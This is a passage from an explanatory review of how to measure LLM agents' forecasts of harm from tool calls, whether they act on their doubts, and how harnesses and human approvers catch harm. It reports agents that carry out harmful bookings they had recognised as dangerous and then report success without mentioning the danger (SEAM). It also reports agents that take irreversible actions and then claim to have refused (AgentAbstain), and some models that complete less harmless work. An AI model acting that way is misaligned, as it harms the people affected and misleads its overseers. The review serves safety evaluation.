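An agent could assign a 95% probability to success and to having made the correct call, and both forecasts would look good. The same agent might have assigned only a 1% probability to harm. The question should therefore name an event that can be checked against the ledger, such as "Within 30 days, Orla Brandt will receive a message about this invoice that the designer did not request."

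An agent can be too confident about one event and not confident enough about another. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents do simulated household chores and state, at each step, how sure they were of that step and how likely they were to finish the task. Late in the runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its steps was 31 percentage points too low, while its forecast of finishing was 42 points too high.

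A single confidence score can also combine different kinds of doubt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asks the agent to state its confidence in the action separately from its doubt about whether the user has fully specified the request. If the agent doesn't know which of two customers named Brandt to bill, the designer can tell it, but she may know no more than the agent about what the billing service does internally.

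Forecasts about single calls don't give the risk of a whole job either, so a tester who wants that risk has to ask the agent about the whole job. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each with a 1% chance of harm. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If a single fault would make all of them harmful, the chance is 1%. Lin and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step while the product of its step forecasts is badly wrong about the task's chance of success.

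### Choosing the moment

A forecast can prevent harm only if the agent makes it before calling the tool. *World Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which models predict how a simulated world will change, enforces this by requiring them to submit the action and the prediction together, before any feedback.

 

Asking the agent during a job shows whether it revises its view as evidence comes in. After the call, the agent also has the returned message, so the question is then whether harm has already happened. A good answer is still useful then, because the designer has two weeks to cancel a reminder.

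Whenever the tester asks the agent how likely a call is to do harm, the call should go ahead regardless of the answer, which is safe if the tool is simulated. If the harness blocks every call that the agent rates above 5%, the tester can't learn how many of the blocked calls would have done harm, and the remaining calls are a biased sample. Lin and colleagues advise switching off such controls during an evaluation or correcting for the selection they cause.

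The tester should also repeat calls. Damage can vary between runs of the same task, so one outcome can't show whether a forecast of a 20% chance of damage was right. Twenty or thirty runs, each starting from a freshly built database as Khurdi's did, would give a damage rate to compare with the forecast.

### Three measures and a worked example

Let $p_i$ be the probability of harm that the agent states for call $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the call does harm and 0 if it doesn't. To measure calibration, the tester sorts the $n$ calls into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar forecasts. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the mean forecast $\bar{p}_m$ and the observed rate $\bar{y}_m$ in each group, weighted by the group's size:

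$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\right|.$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

An agent gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability it actually believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give harmful calls higher probabilities than harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful call has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

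$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_i = p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls. It gives 150 of them a 1% chance of harm, and 3 do harm (2%). It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 15 do harm (30%). The calibration error is

$$\frac{150}{200}\,|0.02 - 0.01| + \frac{50}{200}\,|0.30 - 0.10| = 0.0075 + 0.05 = 0.0575.$$

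For the Brier score, each harmful call rated at 1% adds $0.99^2$, each harmless one adds $0.01^2$, and so on:

$$\frac{3(0.99)^2 + 147(0.01)^2 + 15(0.90)^2 + 35(0.10)^2}{200} \approx 0.077.$$

The tester can compare this agent with one that always forecasts a 9% chance of harm, the average rate (18 in 200). The tester can also recalibrate the agent's forecasts by replacing each "1%" with 2% and each "10%" with 30%.

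| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own (1% or 10%) | 0.0575 | 0.077 | 0.82 |
| Always 9% | 0 | 0.082 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated (2% or 30%) | 0 | 0.067 | 0.82 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which calls to check. Although the agent's forecasts are far too low, they identify a group of calls that are fifteen times as dangerous as the rest. Recalibrating the forecasts corrects the numbers without changing how the calls are ranked.

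Splitting the Brier score shows how these two qualities combine. With $\bar{y}$ as the overall rate of harm,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\bar{p}_m - \bar{y}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\bar{y}_m - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{constant forecast}}.$$

Here that is $0.010 - 0.015 + 0.082 = 0.077$. The agent gains a little more by separating risky calls from safe ones than it loses by understating the risk.

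These 200 calls give strong evidence that the agent underestimates harm among the calls it rated at 10%, but only weak evidence that it does so among the 150 it rated at 1%. If the true rate among those 150 were 1%, there would still be a 19% chance that three or more did harm, so the agent may be right about them. If the true rate among the calls rated at 10% were 10%, the chance of 15 or more harmful calls would be below one in 10,000. The recalibrated score is also too favorable, because the corrections were fitted to the same calls used to compute it. A tester should fit the corrections on one set of calls and score them on another.

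### Rare harm and severe harm

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a poor measure of forecasts about rare events. In the example, predicting "no harm" for every call is right 91% of the time but catches none of the 18 harmful calls. Treating every 10% forecast as an alarm catches 15 of them but is only 81% accurate, because it also flags 35 harmless calls. If one call in a thousand did harm, always predicting "no harm" would be 99.9% accurate.

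Brier scores also tend to be close together when harm is rare, so it helps to compare each one with the score for a constant forecast of 9%. The agent's score is 5.6% better than that baseline, and the recalibrated score is 18% better.

Testers often make harm more common than it is in real use, since otherwise they would wait a long time to see any. The correct forecasts then differ between the test and real use. Suppose half of the test calls do harm, and the agent correctly gives one call an 80% chance, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of real calls do harm, the odds for a similar-looking call are

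$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.01/0.99}{0.5/0.5} \approx 0.04,$$

or a probability of about 4%. An agent that carried its 80% over to real work would raise far too many alarms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because readers otherwise tend to apply it outside the test.

These measures, like a count of harmless trials, don't reflect how bad the harm is, so an unwanted reminder and a double charge both count as $y = 1$. Some systems combine severity and probability in one number. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), for example, prompts a language model to score a tool call's risk from 0 to 1, where 0.85 or more means "highly risky or dangerous operations". A tester can't check such a score against a frequency, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such calls do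 harm.

It is better to ask the agent for the probability of each kind of harm and to record the size of the harm separately, in euros or hours of repair. A 10% chance of a reminder that loses the designer 5 euros' worth of goodwill is an expected loss of 50 cents. A 1% chance of a 1,200-euro loss is an expected loss of 12 euros, so the less likely harm deserves more attention. Vague severity levels don't allow this calculation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that it is often unclear whether the steps on such scales represent comparable increases in harm.

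### Agents expect more success than they achieve

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of agents' forecasts. It used 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated the chance of success at different points. The estimating copies could read the code but not run it. Before the attempt they had only the task and the project, and afterwards they also had the proposed solution.

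| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every forecast was too high on average and scored worse than always predicting the model's actual success rate. That constant prediction would give Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models, while their best forecasts scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The actual success rate is known only after the tasks are finished, but a developer could estimate it from a few dozen earlier tasks.

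All three models' forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better before a solution was available (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64) than after (0.51 to 0.58). With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution leads the model to give less weight to the task's difficulty. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a solution that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

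Forecasts of success fell as the work went on, even in attempts that succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was similar in successful and failed attempts. Of the three points measured, its calibration error was lowest halfway through, but only because its falling average was then close to the actual success rate. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, which means its forecasts separated successful attempts from failed ones barely better than chance.

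Asking the reviewing copy to find bugs before giving a forecast reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The search sometimes clearly helped, as when a copy doing an ordinary review gave one solution an 85% chance of success, while a copy asked to find bugs discovered that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%.

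For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug-finding instruction lowered forecasts by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so it did little to separate the two. Mathematically recalibrating the forecasts made without the instruction reduced the error to 0.01. Forecasts from Claude and Gemini fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, which suggests that these models found real problems, but neither difference was statistically significant. Operators who have records of past outcomes should try recalibration first, and use bug-finding prompts where they help rank successful attempts above failed ones.

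Asking several models does not ensure an accurate prediction. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Agents were also overconfident in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026). They built models to forecast investment returns and estimated the chance that each model would beat the historical average on later data. In simulated experiments, when four agents judged that they had found something, their average estimates ranged from 54% to 69%, but only 8% to 48% of their models beat the historical average. The exact probability added almost no information beyond the agent's yes-or-no conclusion.

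### Search results raise confidence and code errors lower it

Using a tool can itself change an agent's confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: without tools, with tools it was told to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

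| Questions | Tool | Without tools | Instructed to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code interpreter | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A code interpreter returns an error when a program fails, which signals to the model that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the model seems to treat the search itself as a reason to trust its answer.

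This fits the earlier finding that agents react much more to explicit errors than to plausible wrong values. But the type of tool and the type of question changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The model's confidence in mathematics also started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. Even with the code interpreter, the model was nearly 90% sure of wrong answers.

Neither tool changes anything in the world, so the study doesn't cover tools like `send_invoice`. If the explanation is right, a tool that returns "sent" whatever happens should inflate the agent's confidence much as a search engine does. Reading the record back should also help, because that check can visibly fail. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

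### Training an agent to forecast

Training can reward an agent for honest confidence as well as for correct answers. Let $q$ be the agent's stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A simple reward subtracts the squared error:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

This reward encourages honesty, but it gives the agent almost nothing for trying hard questions. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. An agent that has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence earns $p^2$ on average, which is 0.01 when $p = 0.1$. In Xuan and colleagues' tests on a set of factual questions absent from training, this reward cut the calibration error of the 3B model from 0.610 to 0.027, but accuracy fell from 35% to 21%.

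Their remedy keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = y\left[1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right)\right] - (1-y)\,\beta_2 q^2.$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the two weights are equal, $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the agent still does best by stating its true probability of being correct, which earns it $p + \beta p^2$ on average. At $p = 0.1$, this is at least ten times the earlier reward. If the weights differ, the agent no longer does best by stating the true probability.

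With this reward, the calibration error on the same questions fell from 0.610 to 0.192, while accuracy rose slightly to 37%. AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, so the model's confidence also became a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gains were smaller in competition mathematics, where the calibration error on AIME 2024 fell from 0.69 to 0.57. All the models had between three and seven billion parameters, and much larger models may respond differently.

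Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to forecast the outcome of a whole task. At every step, a seven-billion-parameter model stated its chance of succeeding at a simulated household chore. It attempted each chore six times during training, and the result of each attempt served as the correct answer for every forecast made during that attempt. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and task success did not decline.

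Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054. The agent also got somewhat better at ranking steps by their chance of success. Among the 10% of early steps it was most confident about, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

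The agent had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. In a second environment, a set of text games, it did get better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps. With a tool such as `send_invoice`, an agent might similarly know that the tool is risky but not whether a particular invoice will cause trouble. An operator could identify risky tools from a list, without any training.

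*ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to forecast what their next step will do. An agent that confidently and correctly predicts that a check will fail earns the full reward for its forecast. This approach looks easier to extend to side effects, because the agent has no reason to make its forecasts optimistic.

### Scoring forecasts over a whole run

When an agent makes a forecast at every step, an average can hide large errors. Lin and colleagues published a protocol for evaluating such forecasts in August 2026. They had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions in up to six steps each. Its overall calibration error was 0.125, but its forecasts of success were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. These errors partly offset each other in the overall figure. Recalibrating all the forecasts together reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence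 almost unchanged.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make better forecasts. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct answers (72% compared with 66%) but had twice the calibration error and was overconfident at every step.

In the household chores, a logistic model that used only the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than Qwen3.5-9B did, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.53. Failed attempts tend to take more steps, so a high step count suggests failure. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance, at 0.29, meaning it was usually more confident in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded. Recalibration brought its calibration error to 0.000 by turning nearly every forecast into the average success rate.

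Four of the protocol's rules carry over to forecasts of harm:

- Report the gap between forecast and outcome separately for early and late calls, and say whether the forecasts were too high or too low.
- Compare the agent with a simple forecast that uses only information available at the time. For harm, each tool's past harm rate would be a good choice.
- Report the calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC together.
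- Treat a whole run as one unit when calculating margins of error, since all of its forecasts share the same outcome.

### How little of the evidence concerns harm

Kaddour and colleagues, Xuan and colleagues, Hathidara, and Lin and colleagues scored forecasts of success, a correct answer or a correct step. Their results don't show how well agents predict harm, because an agent can cause damage while doing what the user asked, as some did in SABench's office tasks. An agent that is overconfident about success may well be overconfident about safety too, but this is a guess.

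No published study appears to have asked an agent, before a tool call, to estimate the probability of a specific side effect and then scored the estimates, though several have run similar tests.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents about the effects of each action only after they had taken it. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carried out 100 tasks in a simulated home. After each action, they said whether it had advanced the task, changed nothing or undone earlier progress, and how sure they were. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. The calibration error ranged from 0.06 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.30 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every model's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy when it judged the current state of the task than when it judged what had just changed.

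The models often failed to notice that they had lost progress. One agent dropped its bread, took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence. DeepSeek dropped a mop and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. The agent could see these effects in its next image, whereas the reminder from `send_invoice` leaves no sign in the reply.

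Before an action, the model trained in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) lists several ways other people might respond and gives each a probability. It could perhaps estimate how Orla Brandt would react to a reminder, but not whether the billing service will send one.

Other systems use a separate predictor instead of the agent's own forecast. *NEXUS* (2026) uses nine features of a plan, such as its length and whether it includes irreversible steps, to estimate whether the plan is unsafe. On a benchmark of 428 artificial plans, recalibration reduced the estimator's calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines models that predict whether an action will be safe. One of its alternatives runs the action in a separate copy of the environment, instead of predicting the result,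 and checks the outcome against safety rules. Where such a copy exists, running the action there should usually be more reliable than any forecast.

The wording of a question about harm also matters. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models to predict how often they would misbehave in nine tests of behaviour such as misusing a tool or lying under pressure. Their predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced a similar correlation of 0.28. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. A tester should therefore ask "What is the chance that this call sends the customer a second message?" rather than "What is the chance that you will cause harm?"

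The missing experiment would not be hard to build with simulated tools. The tester could write many versions of `send_invoice`, some with hidden reminders or duplicate emails, and ask the agent for the probability of each effect before every call. The main difficulty is the number of calls required. Checking whether forecasts of 1% are accurate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent calls with that forecast. With only a few hundred, a tester can check the higher forecasts but not the lowest ones.

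## Checking whether the agent acts on its own doubts

Forecasting harm doesn't prevent it if the agent makes the tool call anyway. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 30% chance that a call to `send_invoice` will reach the wrong customer, then sends the invoice without looking up the customer number. The designer is no better off than with an agent that had no doubts. A tester therefore has to score the agent's decisions as well as its stated probabilities, and needs a rule for when a doubt is large enough to act on.

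### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a call does harm, $L$ the cost of that harm, and $c$ the cost of a check that would prevent it. Without the check, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, the agent pays $c$. The agent should check first when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a check costs $20 and the harm costs $1,500, the threshold is 20/1,500, or 1.33%.

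A small forecasting error can be expensive near the threshold. In the earlier calibration example, the agent gave each of 150 calls a 1% chance of harm, but 3 of them (2%) caused harm. If it follows the rule, it skips all 150 checks, saving $3,000 but losing $4,500 to the three harms.

The agent gave the other 50 calls a 10% chance of doing harm, and 15 of them (30%) did. That error is larger but makes no difference if the agent follows the rule, because 10% is far above 1.33%. If the agent ignores its forecasts, these 50 calls do the most harm.

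| What the agent does | Checks | Harms not prevented | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0 | 18 | $27,000 |
| Applies the rule to its own forecasts | 50 | 3 | $5,500 |
| Applies the rule to the true rates | 200 | 0 | $4,000 |

This agent would save $21,500 by acting on the forecasts it already has, compared with $1,500 from perfect forecasts. A calibration score can't reveal that the agent fails to act on its forecasts, because the forecasts are the same either way. A tester can calculate all three totals from the effect ledger, the agent's forecasts and a record of which calls it checked.

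Most checks are imperfect. If a check prevents only a share $h$ of the harms, the threshold rises to $c/(hL)$. When $h$ is 80%, the threshold is 1.67%, and checking the 150 calls is still worthwhile because it prevents $3,600 of harm for $3,000. When $h$ is 50%, the threshold is 2.67%, so the agent is right to skip those checks even though its forecasts are too low. A check may also stop harmless calls by mistake, which adds the cost of the lost work to the cost of checking.

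### When to decline without checking

An agent can also decline to act. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this choice for agents that rely on facts remembered from earlier sessions. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably use the address for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it from a score for the memory alone.

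Suppose there really is a 28% chance that the address is wrong. A check costs $2 and gives the right answer nine times in ten, and declining to ship costs $20. The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

| Cost of shipping to a wrong address | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about $34 | Ship without checking |
| About $34 to $411 | Check, then ship only if the check confirms the address |
| Above about $411 | Decline without checking |

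An address still has a 4% chance of being wrong after a check confirms it. For a very valuable parcel, that risk makes the $2 check a waste of money. A perfect check would remove this upper limit on the value of parcels worth checking.

The paper's system, AMV-Guard, works out which remembered facts an action depends on and selects checks that could change the decision. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use, its checking cost was 33.9% lower than that of a fixed policy with the same information. Both let every safe action proceed and stopped every harmful one. A policy that ran every available check still let harmful actions through at a rate of 23.67%, presumably because it went ahead when a check was unavailable or wrong. In another environment, AppWorld, a simplified version of AMV-Guard reduced the checking cost by 21.3% but completed slightly fewer tasks.

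### Models that don't respond to the stakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a similar rule when answering questions. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer earned nothing. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

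The models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference. All ten models scored higher on a very hard exam when an outside rule applied the threshold to their stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's average under high penalties, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But none of the ten reached zero, the score for declining every question. Their confidence on this exam was badly inflated, and much of the gain therefore came from answering fewer questions.

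Models sometimes act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B declined more often when it was less confident. When the instructions set a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

### Evidence that changes the decision but not the forecast

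*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) compared the probabilities twelve models stated with the decisions they made on questions nobody could answer reliably, such as whether a share would close higher ten trading days later. Each model could give a probability, search for information available up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The study asked the same 40 questions with different amounts of market data.

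| Evidence shown | Models chose to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for something else | 3.5% |

The agent chose to answer 48 percentage points more often with the full panel than with no evidence, but the average distance of its stated probabilities from 50% rose by only 3 points, from 4.7 to 7.7. Its answers with the full panel scored worse than always saying 50% (Brier scores of 0.281 and 0.250, where lower is better).

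The panels in that comparison contained real data. To find out whether the data itself mattered, Aggarwal ran a separate test on 24 price questions that included fabricated panels. Models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full, genuine one. The rate was 38.3% when the technical indicators came from another date and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false. A professional-looking panel had about the same effect whether or not its data was true.

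Two controls rule out the simpler explanations that the models could not read the panels or could not recognise an unpredictable outcome. The models answered nearly every question that the data could settle, and 99.9% of those answers were right. Telling them to classify the question before acting cut the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough left it at 47.6%. After classifying a question as unpredictable, the models answered it only 0.4% of the time.

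Answering is a mild kind of action, though, since "52%" is arguably an honest reply to a question about a share price. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% lowers the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. Answer rates also varied widely between models. In the test with fabricated panels, the increase came mainly from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the genuine one and 70.8% with false indicators. Both OpenAI models answered nearly every time whatever they were shown, and four other models never answered, though one mostly produced unreadable output.

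Aggarwal then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. It no longer answered any of the 40 original questions at any level of evidence, but it still answered the matched questions that the data could settle. These results depended on the response format. When the format left no room for reasoning, the trained models' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, and on unanswerable ones they often requested a useless search instead of declining. One model trained on a slightly smaller set did worse, answering all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather with probabilities that averaged 18.5 points from 50%. An operator who trains an agent to decline should therefore test it in the exact output format it will use in deployment.

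### Agents that recognise a harm and carry it out

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a colleague's email asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the water temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei Lin is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No single page contains a warning, so the agent has to combine the two facts. Each task also has a harmless version to detect agents that refuse everything. In the harmless version of the spa task, the water is 32 °C.

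The team ran models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, with and without written reasoning where possible. They also showed some of these models the same pages separately and asked whether to proceed or stop.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the harm | 70.9–91.6% | 17.5–51.9% |
| Answered "stop" to the harmful task when asked | 62–73% | 90–97% |
| Answered "stop" to the harmless twin when asked | 38–44% | 9–15% |

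Without reasoning, the models were poor at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, so many of their failures may have happened because they didn't recognize the harm. With reasoning, the models judged well when asked, but 81–89% of the harms they carried out were ones they had said to stop. One DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning in at least 81% of its harmful runs. Another model noted during a run that an MRI scan was "dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker", then confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the danger.

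A correct answer outside the task doesn't prove that the agent had the same doubt while working, because the question presents all the relevant pages together. The team therefore paused some runs just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points when agents ran without reasoning and 11.5 points when they ran with it. If the personal fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier, the agents answered "stop" in 2–14% of harmful tasks. Apparently, they were no longer taking the fact into account when they decided. When the user's instruction stated the hazard in one sentence, agents took the harmful action in 1.1–22.0% of runs.

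The leading proprietary models did much better on safety but completed less of the harmless work, which a tester who measured only harm would miss. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the harm and completed 78.4% of the harmless twins. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort carried out 3.6% of the harms and completed 83.6% of the twins. The other models in the table completed at least 91.8%.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They edited the models' internal activity to push the verdict on a forbidden action towards "block". This changed the models' preference for the action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an edit aimed directly at the action. In one model, Mistral Small, editing the activity behind the verdict strongly affected the later action only when the edit changed the written verdict. That may help explain why classifying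 the question first worked so well in Aggarwal's experiment, although asking for a verdict had much less effect in SEAM.

Some agents express doubt only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, so the tester should use the log of tool calls to determine whether the agent acted or refused.

### Applying the rule outside the agent

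If an agent doesn't act on its doubts, the harness can do so for it. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that estimates how likely each call is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. The controller then runs the call, verifies it first, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The available options depend on whether the call can be reversed. The controller can try a file edit in a sandbox, for example, but not a bank transfer.

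They tested CASEL in a simulation with twenty sets of 6,000 runs, each run consisting of 20 actions. All the methods in this table had the same computing cost:

| How the controller directs its checks | Runs with a severe side effect | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty alone | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| By probability times consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification as its only check | 15.53% | 0% |

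CASEL roughly halved severe side effects compared with ranking by uncertainty, although slightly fewer runs finished without error (47.0% compared with 48.8%). Simply multiplying probability by consequence was at least as safe, so CASEL's main advantage over that method is interrupting people less. The safety gain disappeared when the controller could only verify calls.

The simulation assumes that verification removes 58% of failures, a sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. The figure for approval is far higher than any study of real people has found, so a real system that sends its irreversible calls to a person would probably prevent less harm than the simulated one.

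Another approach is to learn from what happens when an agent acts, searches or asks. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available option from there. They used the 3,115 outcomes to train a separate controller, which raised the overall score of an agent based on Qwen3-4B by up to 0.0575. The gain is modest, but a tester can use the same method to find out whether a skipped check would have helped.

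### What approval costs and how much it catches

Asking a person takes time, and people often approve requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. Some saw a conventional prompt, while others saw a display that repeated the user's restriction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that a report contained the raw invoice rows the user wanted kept private.

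In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a short simulated day. The agent took 18 scripted actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved every action individually, while others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action.

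| Study | How people decided | Unwanted requests approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds per decision (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Display of consequences | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds per decision (median) |
| Yan | Prompt for every action | 40.3% | 142 seconds for 18 prompts (mean) |
| Yan | Prompts under their own rules | 66.8% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules (mean) |

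In the study by Hossain and colleagues, most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With a plain chronological log containing the same facts as the new display, the unsafe approval rate was 32.5%, and its difference from the display's rate could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests with the display (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%). Reviewers may do worse at catching unsafe requests in real use, because such requests are much rarer there than in this experiment.

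Yan's standing rules left most decisions unsettled, since participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". The approval rates don't directly measure harm, because some extra actions were mild. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example. But more than a third of those who saw every prompt also approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

An agent that asks a person a question can wait far longer for the answer than the seconds the person spends reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval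 of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also reading less carefully.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage, and problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the prompts didn't explain the effect on users' files.

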